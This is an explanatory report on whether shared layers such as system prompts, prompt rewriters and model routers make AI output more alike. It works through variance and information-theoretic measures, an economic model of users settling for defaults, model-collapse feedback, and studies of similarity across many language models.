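# Do shared rewriters, routers and system prompts make AI output more alike?

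## What is a shared layer, and what counts as homogenization?

A shared layer is a component that sits between many users and an AI model and applies the same policy to all their requests. It may be a system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the user's first message. It may be a rewriter, a model that edits or expands a user's request before the main model answers it, or polishes text the user wrote. It may also be a router, which decides which of several models answers. Users do not choose these components, and many do not know they exist.

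The worry about such layers is that people who want different things may get results that differ less than they should. AI models already give rather similar answers without a layer, so the difficulty is working out what a layer adds to that similarity. Homogenization here means a decrease, relative to a stated comparison, in the differences between outputs or in the part of those differences that comes from the users.

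### One request, from the user to the model and back

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to "write a toast for my sister's wedding". The request leaves out nearly everything that would make the toast personal, such as whether the sister likes jokes, whether the family is religious, and which guests aren't speaking to each other, so the system has to fill the gaps. Its reply to a request like this, in which the user states no preferences, is its default output.

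The company behind a chatbot has usually filled in some details in advance, through the system prompt. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a hierarchy of instructions. The model's developer sets the top-level rules, which nobody further down can override. A business that builds a product on the model can add its own instructions. For example, a wedding-planning site might ask for short, cheerful replies. The user's message ranks below both. In the paper's example, a system prompt forbids copyrighted material, so the model refuses a user who wants a picture of Mario and Luigi.

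A system prompt is ordinary prose that anyone could read, but most providers keep theirs confidential and instruct the model not to reveal it, partly to protect their methods and partly because people who know the safeguards can get around them more easily. Some companies publish at least part of theirs, sometimes only after public pressure. Users can often add their own instructions or pick a preset personality. OpenAI, for instance, offers ChatGPT users base styles such as Friendly, with controls for warmth and enthusiasm. But Neumann and colleagues place such settings near the bottom of the hierarchy, below instructions that users can't see or change.

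A provider can change a system prompt just by editing its text. On 9 July 2025 xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, deleted a line from Grok's prompt that encouraged politically incorrect claims. On 12 July it added a similar line back, and on 15 July it added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI's founder. Each edit applied to everyone who used the Grok function that the prompt controlled.

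Some products have a rewriter that changes the user's request. It might turn the seven words into a paragraph requesting a warm two-minute speech with one childhood memory and a gentle joke. The product's operator chooses the rewriter and sets its instructions. Some products show the user the longer request, so the user can delete the joke from it. In others, the user sees only the finished toast and may not realise that the rewriter added a joke to the request. Other rewriters edit text the user has written. Someone who drafts the toast alone and then presses a button to polish it can compare the two versions and reject the changes, so this layer is the easiest to notice and refuse.

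The operator also sets the router's rule, which may depend on the request's difficulty, its subject or the cost of answering it. A request for a toast is easy and would probably go to a fast, cheap model. If the user mentions that the bride's father died in the spring, the router may send the message to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a September 2025 statement (reproduced in Willison, 2025) that the system may switch models mid-chat when the conversation turns sensitive or emotional. The switch is temporary and applies to single messages, and ChatGPT will tell the user which model is active when asked.

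Products differ in the order of these steps, and many have only one or two of them. At the end, the model writes the toast a fragment at a time, choosing each fragment with some randomness, so the same request will usually produce a different toast on a second try. Most users read only one version. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond One Output* that reading a single output hides patterns across outputs. Their example is "Elara Voss", a name that models give to invented characters remarkably often, although it appeared in no public record or published text before 2023. Someone who reads only one story with that name has no reason to suspect that it recurs in others.

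### How many people share a layer

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users that autumn, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

These totals matter more because most users don't change the product's defaults. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its popular GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and after many users complained, Turley spoke to Alex Heath of The Verge. *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, Heath's article, reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, "the vast majority of whom only use the default model". Heath was paraphrasing Turley's reasoning and gave no percentage. In the interview itself, published as *The head of ChatGPT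 on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, Turley talks of keeping "the simplicity for the 90 percent" and offering everyone else a setting that shows the whole list of models, though his 90 percent sounds more like a round number than a measurement.

Firmer evidence for this comes from usage figures that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disclosed that month. The share of Plus subscribers who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from 7% to 24%, and the share of free users from under 1% to 7%. (A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers.) Willison (2025) read this as a sign of how few people had ever used the old menu to switch models. The Plus figure is more telling because these people paid for the product, yet 93% of them did not use a reasoning model on a typical day before the rise.

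In January 2026 OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure somewhat overstates users' tendency to keep the default model, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers. In the February figures that Faisal gives, about one in 18 weekly users had a personal subscription, so perhaps nearer 2% of the people who could choose GPT-4o did so each day. That is still a very small share for a model whose removal had caused an outcry.

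When OpenAI changes the default model, it changes ChatGPT for nearly everyone. It did this again in May 2026 with GPT-5.5 Instant, which was more accurate and more personalized and used fewer gratuitous emoji, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Still, users did not all share an identical layer. The enhanced personalization went first to Plus and Pro subscribers on the web, and paying users could keep the previous model for three months.

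### Spread and user-specific variation

Suppose a thousand people ask an AI for a toast, and the toasts vary a good deal. The variation may reflect differences between the people, so that a comedian's brother gets jokes and a vicar's daughter gets a psalm. It may also be random, in which case the comedian's brother could get the psalm.

Spread is how much the outputs differ from one another, whatever causes the difference. User-specific variation is the part of the spread that follows differences between users in what they want, know or believe. A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, separates the two. Put each toast on a scale from solemn to funny, call its position Y, and call the user U. Then:

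Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | U]) + E[Var(Y | U)]

E[Y | U] is the average toast one user would get over many tries, so the first term on the right is the variance between users' averages. The second term is the variance among the toasts a single user would get, averaged over all users.

Now take users whose preferences, X, have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that without a layer each gets exactly the toast he or she wants. Total variance is 1, and all of it follows the users. Then insert a layer that halves each user's deviation from the mean and adds a random amount e, unrelated to the user, with variance 0.75:

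Y = X/2 + e

Var(Y) = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

Halving the deviations quarters their variance, which gives the 0.25. The total variance is unchanged, but only a quarter of it now comes from differences between users.

Users might notice a change that measuring the spread alone would miss. Someone who wants a toast at +1 now gets +0.5 on average, and someone who wants −1 gets −0.5. If the random part follows a bell curve, about one time in five the person who wanted the funnier toast receives the more solemn of the two.

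The squared gap between each toast and what its user wanted averages 1, of which 0.25 comes from the pull towards the middle and 0.75 from the random part. A system that gave all thousand people the same middling toast would also score 1, so by this measure the layer that preserves the full spread does no better than one that eliminates it. Removing the random part cuts total variance to 0.25, which looks like severe homogenization, but users are better off with less variety here because the average squared gap also falls to 0.25.

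A layer can also shift all outputs in the same direction without making them more alike. If a new system prompt makes every toast one unit funnier, both terms of the equation stay the same. By the definition above, that is not homogenization, even if it changes the toasts of a thousand people who didn't ask for it. Some of the Grok edits may have been of this kind.

The between-user term also includes differences between users that have nothing to do with taste. In December 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, OpenAI stopped routing harder questions from free users and Go subscribers to a reasoning model. If people on more expensive plans get answers in a different style as a result, variance between users rises because of their subscriptions rather than their tastes. Guessing someone's tastes from a name or dialect raises a similar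 problem. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a review of research on variation in model outputs, notes a trade-off between personalization and stereotyping. To isolate user-specific variation, a researcher has to find out what users want and use that in the equation in place of U.

The researcher also needs several outputs per user, because with only one toast each, they can't tell a user's taste from luck. With five each, the variance of the users' averages in the example would be 0.25 + 0.75/5 = 0.40, and the researcher would have to subtract the 0.15 due to noise. Five is realistic because the 13 researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed often sampled five to ten outputs to get a feel for a model's behaviour.

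Variation is not good in itself. Everyone who asks for the capital of France should get the same answer. Dhingra gives the harder case of a person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain, where the medical facts and dosage limits should not vary but the range of treatments offered should be wide. In open-ended conversation, Dhingra argues, different users should get different replies, but each user's replies should stay consistent with that user's established preferences. In the equation, this means a large first term and a small second one.

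### How researchers measure differences between texts

Reif and colleagues observe that natural language has no agreed units of variation. One of their interviewees had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots might differ, but the boy was always named Joe and the dog was always named Fido. She asked, "Is that similar?", and the answer depends on how similarity is measured.

The commonest one is probably embedding similarity. A model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The researcher then computes the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

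cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. If the average over all pairs rises, the texts have become more alike. The method takes little compute and needs no human judgement about categories, but it is hard to say what the number measures. Vectors tend to reflect subject matter strongly, so a toast that praises marriage and one that mocks it may score as similar. A shared stock opening line can raise all the scores. The average also cannot show whether the toasts form one loose group or a few tight clusters.

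To measure entropy, a researcher sorts the toasts into types and computes H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each type. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of distinct answers. With four types at 25% each, the effective number is 4. With one type at 85% and three at 5%, it is about 1.8, although a plain count would still find four. The effective number is easier to interpret than a cosine, but it depends on how the researcher draws the categories. The stories about Joe and Fido look varied when sorted by wording but form a single type when sorted by the characters' names. Entropy also treats all types as equally far apart, so two kinds of joke count as being as different as a joke and a prayer.

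For questions of fact or opinion, researchers can instead split the answers into separate claims and count the distinct ones. This gets closer to what people learn from the system. But a claim that appears in one answer out of a thousand counts as much as one that appears in nine hundred, false claims raise the total, and longer answers usually contain more claims. Dhingra also reports that current models tend to pack several perspectives into one answer and vary little from answer to answer. Counting claims can miss this lack of variation, because the total is ten whether everybody receives the same essay with ten viewpoints or ten people each receive a different viewpoint.

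All of these measures, applied to a pile of outputs, fail one simple test. Collect the thousand toasts, shuffle them, and hand them back at random. Average similarity, entropy and the number of claims stay exactly as they were, while the link between users and toasts has gone. To detect the loss, a researcher has to keep track of who received what. With embeddings, that means comparing the similarity of one user's outputs with the similarity of different users' outputs. With categories, entropy splits much as variance does:

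H(Y) = I(Y; U) + H(Y | U)

The mutual information I(Y; U) measures how much knowing the user helps predict the type of toast. After the shuffle, it falls to about zero.

Reading the outputs is still a useful check. Reif and colleagues built GROVE, a tool that draws many outputs as overlapping paths through a single graph, and tested it in three studies with 40 to 47 participants each. People judged which of two sets was more diverse more accurately with the graph, but they did better on finer differences with a plain list of the texts.

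### Compared with what?

Homogenization is a fall in how much outputs vary, so measuring it requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline changes how large a rewriter's effect looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that toasts have a spread of 1.0 when people write them unaided, 0.4 when a bare model writes them, and 0.3 when the same model has a rewriter in front of it. The rewriter accounts for only a seventh of the total fall from unaided writing, but it removes a quarter of the bare model's spread.

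Comparing AI output with the work of people who don't use AI measures the combined effect of the model and any layers around it. Dhingra cites 2025 work by Moon and colleagues, who found that each additional essay from a model adds less new content than each additional essay from a person. This finding is informative about models, but it can't show whether any particular layer is responsible.

To isolate a layer's effect, the right comparison is the same model without the layer, on the same requests. Padmakumar and He (2024) used a similar logic. They found that essays people wrote with an aligned model, one with further training to behave as people prefer, were less diverse than essays people wrote with a base model, which lacks that training. Both groups had AI help, so the help itself cannot explain the gap. Outsiders often cannot run the equivalent test on a commercial layer, because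 they cannot remove a confidential system prompt from a consumer app. They can test the underlying model through a developer interface with their own prompts, but the result may not carry over to the product.

Web search is the closest comparison to what many people would do without a chatbot. Someone writing a toast for their sister's wedding might well search for "sister wedding toast" and borrow from one of the first few results. A search engine also applies a common ranking policy to an enormous number of users, but it returns a list, and people pick different things from it. A chatbot whose output looks narrow compared with what people write unaided may look much less narrow compared with the first page of search results.

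## How could one layer make many users' results more alike?

A shared layer can make results more alike by discarding some of what users said they wanted, or by offering a default good enough that users don't bother to say more. Information theory covers the first mechanism. The most complete account of the second is an economic model in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023).

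### What a layer can pass on

Suppose two people ask for a toast for a sister's wedding. One adds that the sister hates fuss, and the other wants to make the whole room cry. A rewriter turns both messages into "Write a warm two-minute toast for a sister's wedding, with one childhood memory and a gentle joke." The main model receives the same prompt for both people, so the two toasts may still differ, but only by chance.

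The general rule is the data-processing inequality. Call the user's preferences U, the request R, and the text that the layer passes on T. If the layer works only from the request, perhaps with some randomness unrelated to the user, then

I(U; T) ≤ I(U; R)

where I is again mutual information. In words, the rewritten text can't reveal more about what the user wants than the request did. The same goes for the finished toast, since the main model works from T.

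The proof is short. Count the information that R and T together carry about U in two ways. Starting from R, T adds nothing, because the layer had only R to work from. Starting from T, the total is I(U; T) plus whatever R would still add. The two totals are equal, so

I(U; T) = I(U; R) − I(U; R | T)

The last term, the loss, measures how much someone who has read the rewritten request could still learn from the original. If the two kinds of wedding guest are equally common, their original requests contain one bit of information about which kind is asking, and the rewritten text contains none.

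Adding randomness does not restore the lost bit of information about the user. If the rewriter picks one of four tones at random, the entropy of its text rises from zero to two bits, but I(U; T) stays at zero because the tone doesn't depend on the user.

The inequality holds only when no further source of information enters, as *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the subject, points out. A layer that can read a user's profile P has such a source, so its limit is I(U; R, P), which can be higher than I(U; R). In *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (2025), AI agents made 50 choices between Facebook pages on behalf of each of 1,000 users. Agents without a profile chose pages that were less distinctive than the ones the users themselves had liked, with a standardized difference of 0.21. A short profile with the user's age, gender and ten liked pages cut the difference by more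 than half, to 0.08.

None of this proves that rewriters make results more alike, because the inequality sets only an upper limit, and a model reading the raw request may fall well short of it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted message. Decrypting it adds no information in the formal sense, but lets a reader with limited computing power use what was already there. Similarly, a rewriter that turns a rambling message into clear instructions could help the model serve that particular user. But *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025) found that rewriters make assumptions about users and sometimes change their intent altogether, which can make the model serve them less well.

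The losses can be large when a rewriter leaves out something the model needs. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, had models solve mathematics problems in several steps, each a separate call to a model. In one version, each step received only the text from the step before. In the other, each step also received the original problem. On a set of competition problems, gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% in the first version and 55.5% in the second. On another set, repeating the problem with nearly all its words replaced by blanks didn't improve accuracy at all, so the gain didn't come from the extra length.

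Small changes to one step's instructions also had a large effect. When a step had to list the quantities in a problem, telling it to keep "every relationship stated between them" cut gemma-3-12B's loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. These figures come from math problems, which have right answers, so they don't measure how much of a user's taste a rewriter loses in a request for something like a wedding toast. Giving the main model the user's own words along with the rewritten version should work there too, because the model then has everything the request contained, and I(U; R, T) equals I(U; R).

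### Users who settle for the default

So far we have treated the request as fixed, but users decide how much to write, and most leave a lot out. Castro and colleagues model that decision.

Each user has a preference θ, a single number, such as how funny a toast should be. Across the population, θ follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The AI has access to this distribution but not to any individual's θ. The distribution is its prior, meaning the distribution it assumes for a user's θ before it receives any input from that user.

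The user sends a signal s, which equals θ plus random noise with variance v. The signal stands for the whole exchange, including follow-up messages and edits, and the user chooses v. A short, vague message has a large v, while a long conversation has a small one. The AI returns its best estimate of θ, a weighted average of the signal and the prior mean:

output = (1 − w)·s + w·μ, where w = v / (σ² + v)

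The weight w on the mean is greater when the signal is less precise. A user who shares nothing has w = 1 and gets μ, the default output.

Precision takes effort. The model sets its cost at λ times the information in the signal, which works out as −½ ln w. The user therefore chooses v to minimize

E[(output − θ)²] + λ·(−½ ln w)

The first part is the expected squared gap between what she gets and what she wants. It equals w(1 − w)σ² + w²(θ − μ)², where the first term comes from noise in her signal and the second from the pull towards the mean. Perfect accuracy would require infinite information, so nobody who uses the AI chooses it.

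She can also do the task herself, which gives her exactly θ at a fixed cost Γ that is the same for everyone. She does this whenever her best result with the AI would cost her more than Γ.

### Working the model with numbers

Take μ = 0, σ² = 1 and λ = 1, and write D for θ², the user's squared distance from the mean. Her loss is

w + (D − 1)w² − ½ ln w

Setting the derivative to zero gives 4(D − 1)w² + 2w − 1 = 0, and the solution that matters is

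w = 1 / (1 + √(4D − 3))

If D is below 0.75, the square root has no real value. The loss then falls all the way to w = 1, so the user does best to share nothing. About 61% of a normal population lies within √0.75 (about 0.87) standard deviations of the mean, and all of these people receive the same toast.

For a user at 2, D is 4 and w is 1/(1 + √13), or about 0.217. On average she gets 2 × (1 − 0.217), or about 1.57. The table adds other users, with Γ set at 1.4, the value Castro and colleagues use in their illustration.

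| User's preference | Average output | Expected squared error | Cost of effort | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.866 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 4.5 (works alone) | 4.5 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The user whose result is furthest from what she wants has moderately unusual tastes rather than very unusual ones. She is at the edge of the default region, where the error in her toast is just too small to be worth correcting. Beyond that edge, users put in more effort as their tastes get rarer, and their errors shrink. Their total loss keeps rising because it includes that effort, and for people with rare tastes most of the loss is the time they spend.

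With Γ at 1.4, the AI stops being worthwhile only about four standard deviations from the mean, so one person in 20,000 works alone. If Γ falls to 1, the boundary drops to about 1.45 standard deviations, and some 15% of people write their own toasts, including the user at 2.

### What happens to variety overall

Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, outputs vary less than preferences do, and that the variance of outputs falls further as communication takes more effort. With the numbers above, variance drops from 1 to about 0.53. About 0.08 of the remaining variance is noise in the users' signals, so user-specific variation falls by more than half.

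When people can also work alone, the theorem is weaker. Variance still falls if λ is at least half of σ², or if Γ is either small enough or large enough. The proof doesn't cover the case where communication takes little effort (λ is below half of σ²) and Γ is in between. In that case, people near the mean may send slightly noisy signals, and their outputs can vary more than their preferences do.

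Making communication easier does not always increase variety, either. Suppose users couldn't tell the AI anything about their tastes. With Γ at 1.4, everyone more than 1.18 from the mean, about 24% of people, would write their own toast, and the variance of all toasts would be about 0.71. If λ fell to 1, nearly all of these people would return to the AI, which would move their toasts towards the middle and reduce the variance to 0.53. The variance would climb back to 1 only as λ fell towards zero. A slightly better interface could therefore reduce variety by attracting people who would otherwise write their own toasts.

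### A small bias in the default

In the calculations so far, the AI's default was at the population's mean. A new line in a system prompt might move it to the right by 0.1. Everyone who keeps accepting the default then gets a toast that is 0.1 funnier. Some other users compensate. Those on the left put in more effort because the default is now further from them, and those on the right put in less because it is closer. With λ = 1 and everyone using the AI, these adjustments cancel about three-fifths of the shift, so the population's average toast moves by about 0.04.

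Castro and colleagues prove that the bias in outputs never exceeds the bias in the AI. The output bias disappears if either communicating with the AI or working without it takes no effort, and it approaches the AI's full bias if both take a great deal of effort. They suggest that an image generator with few controls may therefore pass on more of its bias than a chatbot that users can correct in conversation.

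A small bias is also hard to notice from users' satisfaction. Slightly fewer than half of users gain from the shift and slightly more than half lose. Their gains and losses nearly cancel, so the average loss hardly changes. A provider that surveyed users about a new system prompt might see no difference in satisfaction, even though the prompt had shifted most of the outputs.

The AI's prior can also be too narrow, treating unusual tastes as rarer than they are. Castro and colleagues call this censoring bias. A slight narrowing never hurts users within one standard deviation of the mean, and it may help them, because the AI then gives less weight to the noise in their messages. Users further out have to work harder or give up on the AI. When explaining oneself takes effort and everyone uses the AI, a prior somewhat wider than the population's spread of tastes gives a lower average loss than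 an exact match in all the cases they examined.

### When outputs become training data

People publish what they make with AI, and developers train new models on published text. Castro and colleagues add this loop to their model by making each round's outputs the next AI's prior, while people's real preferences stay fixed.

After one round, the prior has a spike at zero, from the people who took the default, and a hump on either side, from those who asked for something else. Later rounds narrow it. With a narrower prior, any given signal has less weight, so users at the edges must put in more effort to get the same result. Their extra effort only partly offsets this, so the next prior is narrower again. The humps slow the narrowing by attracting the outputs of users near them, so people may settle around a few popular alternatives for a while instead of all converging on one.

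Whether variety disappears depends on how extreme people's preferences can be. If preferences have a limit, outputs collapse to a single point after a finite number of rounds. Someone at the limit, a distance B from the mean, can never gain more than B² by communicating, and eventually any message precise enough to move the AI takes more effort than that gain is worth. If preferences have no limit, someone always has a reason to communicate, so outputs can't collapse in a finite number of rounds, though their variance may still shrink towards zero. If extreme preferences are common enough that the variance of preferences is infinite, the variance of outputs stays infinite too. For the normal distribution, Castro and colleagues believe that the variance of outputs does shrink to zero, but have not proved it.

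The case with a limit is probably the realistic one, since there is a limit to how solemn a toast can be. But the collapse also requires everyone to use the AI, communication to keep taking a lot of effort, and each generation to train only on the previous one's outputs. Relaxing any one of these conditions can prevent the collapse.

If people can work alone with a finite amount of effort, those with rare tastes eventually stop using the AI, and their own work puts variety back into the training data. The AI then improves, they return, and the cycle repeats. With Γ at 1.4 and normally distributed preferences, variance provably never falls below about 0.10, a tenth of its original level. Variety can recover completely if communicating with the AI gets easier fast enough, but if this happens too slowly, the prior may already have collapsed, and what users tell the AI then has no effect on its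 output.

Developers can also mix in fresh human work, and whose work they choose matters more than how much they add. In the simulations, work from the 1% of people with the most extreme preferences kept the variance at 0.57, compared with only 0.05 for work from the 50% nearest the mean, which mostly repeated what the AI already produced.

The assumption that new data replaces the old is especially important. In theoretical work reviewed by *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), the learned variance shrinks towards zero, whatever the size of the model, when AI outputs entirely replace the training data, but training can remain stable when developers add the outputs to the original human data. Mixing in human data helps across many kinds of model, from linear regression to kernel methods, according to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*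 (2026). Real developers keep their old data, so the complete collapse in the model looks more like a limiting case than a forecast.

People who keep working by hand may preserve variety, as Castro and colleagues argue, but still not prevent a loss to everyone. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) study people who work in pairs and choose between doing their share, having AI do it, or doing nothing. Using AI takes less effort, but the quality of its work falls as more people use it. In one example, everyone does the work themselves when AI is unavailable. Once it is available, half switch to it, and the average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25. The authors prove that payoffs always fall when a task ends up with such a mix of human and AI work. The result assumes that heavy use lowers quality, though better training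 data might prevent that.

### How well the assumptions hold

A toast has many features besides how funny it is, and Castro and colleagues expect the same forces to act on each one separately. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) model several features at once in *When to Ask a Question* and find that outputs become alike in exactly the features that users leave unspecified. In their model, each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, though individuals differ from their group on some features.

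Suppose there are ten features, 90% of users belong to the majority, and each preference has a 10% chance of differing from the group's. If the AI asks nothing and gives everyone the majority's version, majority users get nine features right on average and minority users get one, for an overall average of 8.2. Answering a question lowers a user's satisfaction as much as one wrong feature does, so the average would be only 8.1 even if a single answer revealed the user's group with certainty. An AI that maximizes average satisfaction therefore asks nothing, and minority users get a result that is wrong on nearly every feature. Users with rare tastes could get more accurate results through their own effort in the one-dimensional model, but here they depend on the system to ask.

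Some features of the results may also converge faster than others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that common AI tools may standardize how people express and assemble their solutions without necessarily narrowing the strategies behind them. A single number for each output would not show this difference.

The assumption that users know the default is harder to accept. In the model, a user at 2 knows that she will get 0 if she shares nothing. If she wrongly believes the default already suits her, she shares nothing, and her squared error is 4 instead of 0.36. She would probably notice if a toast didn't suit her and complain, but she might not know what an answer to a political question had left out. In *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026), a study of a tool that shows users how common an AI's suggestions are, 10 of the 16 participants said the tool had changed how they thought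 about AI content. One had "never thought about consensus before". The sample is tiny, but it suggests that many users lack the knowledge the model assumes they have.

The AI in the model is also perfect, in that it knows the population's tastes and always returns the best estimate. This strengthens the result, because outputs converge even without any flaw in the AI. Castro and colleagues expect the randomness of real models to reduce homogenization without eliminating it. However, randomness would not make the outputs fit users' tastes better. If the AI drew a random toast from its prior, the expected squared error for a user at 0.5 who shared nothing would rise from 0.25 to 1.25, giving her a stronger reason to explain what she wanted.

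### From one AI to a shared layer

The model has a single AI and no separate layer, and its baseline is what people would have produced alone, so it can't isolate a layer's effect. Its numbers also depend on λ and Γ, which nobody has measured for a real product.

Its mechanism still applies, because it requires only a shared default that takes effort to depart from. A system prompt can move the default, which acts like the bias of 0.1, or steer the model away from unusual answers, which acts like a narrower prior. A router can send short, vague requests to a model with a different default. If several products adopted the same prompt or rewriter, users whom the default didn't suit would also gain less by switching between them.

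Rewriters could make results more alike or less alike. One that shows the user a detailed draft of the request may lower λ, because deleting an unwanted joke takes less effort than describing a whole toast. One that works out of sight and loses detail creates a problem that Castro and colleagues don't consider. Suppose it adds noise with a variance of 1 to every signal. However carefully a user writes her request, the AI can then never give her signal a weight of more than one half, so the user at 2 gets at most 1 on average. Castro and colleagues favour making it easier for users to communicate, but that can't raise the limit unless the user's own words also reach the model.

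## How alike are AI models' answers before any shared layer acts?

When an app gives everyone similar toasts, the cause may be the model rather than a shared layer. Several research teams have studied this by querying models directly, without a consumer app's system prompt, rewriter or router. They generally find that the answers are rather alike, but how alike depends heavily on what they compare the answers with.

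### Fifty answers to one request

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. The requests asked for things like a motto for a self-help page, a joke for May the 4th and a birthday message for a colleague who loves a particular carvery. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (Allen School, 2026).

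Each model answered each request 50 times. The settings left plenty of room for chance, with a temperature of 1 (the model's ordinary level of randomness) and a top-p of 0.9 (which rules out only the least likely words). Jiang and colleagues averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of a model's answers to the same request. This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers were only slightly more varied for requests that at least one human rater thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, with an average similarity of 0.80 against 0.84 for the rest.

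Answers from different models also resembled one another, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, which come from rival companies, averaged 0.81. Both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for the self-help page, though this is less surprising because one company makes both.

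Still, a model's answers were more like its own than like other models'. Answers from one version of GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.88 to each other, 0.82 to those from an earlier version and 0.75 to those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each request and selected the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight models. They would all come from one model if every model had its own distinct way of answering, and from about 22 if the choice of model made no difference.

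### How much of the similarity comes from the request?

The upper figure of 22 comes from a September 2026 reanalysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They used responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models, and collected new ones from 15 more recent models.

Schaeffer and colleagues' most important objection is to the baseline for the 0.8 figure. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, even if their ideas are completely different. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief.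 They identified these pairs first by clustering the vectors, then by having an AI model label the idea in each answer. The typical pair scored 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second.

| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs (Jiang and colleagues) | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, found by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, labelled by a model | 54% | 20% |

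The first row comes from a run with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the ordinary settings gave figures at least as high. A score above 0.8 is therefore poor evidence that two answers contain the same idea. Still, ordinary pairs pass 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, which suggests that models repeat ideas. People repeat ideas too, so this can't show that models do so more than people.

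Users rarely phrase the same request identically, so Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each of 30 requests and gave them to 42 models. Answers to identical wording had an average similarity of 0.821, while answers to an original and its paraphrases averaged 0.781. A rewriter that turned all the paraphrases into one standard sentence might therefore raise the similarity between users' answers by about 0.04. If answers with different ideas already score about 0.7, that would increase the excess over this floor by half or more, even though 0.04 is small on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison is rough, because the floor comes from a different set of requests and models.

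### One river and many small streams

In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to "Write a metaphor about time". They plotted 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw just two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues found that such a plot leaves out most of the variation. In their own data, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of it, depending on the topic and the embedding model. They then had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, read 750 answers from the newer models and note what each compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. There were also many rarer comparisons, such as a glacier and a calligrapher. The shares add to more than 100% because some answers used several metaphors.

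Many of the less common comparisons come from those menus. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of comparisons fell from 6.2 to 1.9. The older answers were even more concentrated, with the river in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. So the claim of two clusters is wrong. The second cluster hardly exists, which if anything makes the models look less varied on this request.

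However, when Schaeffer and colleagues tested 12 topics fixed in advance, including time, love, food and the internet, the models' answers about time were the least varied by the similarity measure that Jiang and colleagues had used. The river has also been a metaphor for time since at least Heraclitus, so people might well give it most often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this with a small crowdsourced pilot, but dropped it because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

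### Asking for something less obvious

Jiang and colleagues found that most of the similarity remained when models used a sampling method called min-p, and concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about other methods, especially as they found no good evidence that min-p increases variety. They instead reworded the request in five ways for each of the 12 topics. One version told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out which metaphor most models would choose and then take a different approach.

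All five wordings increased the measured spread. With the poet wording, the effective rank of the pooled answers, which measures how many independent directions they vary in, rose from 44 to 120. Among the answers that the labelling model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest wordings. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. The new wordings seem to have made models use the most common idea less often without clearly giving them more ideas. Nobody checked the quality of the metaphors.

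A provider could add a line like this to a system prompt or have a rewriter insert it, so a shared layer can make answers more varied as well as more alike. The extra variety would be random, though, rather than specific to each user.

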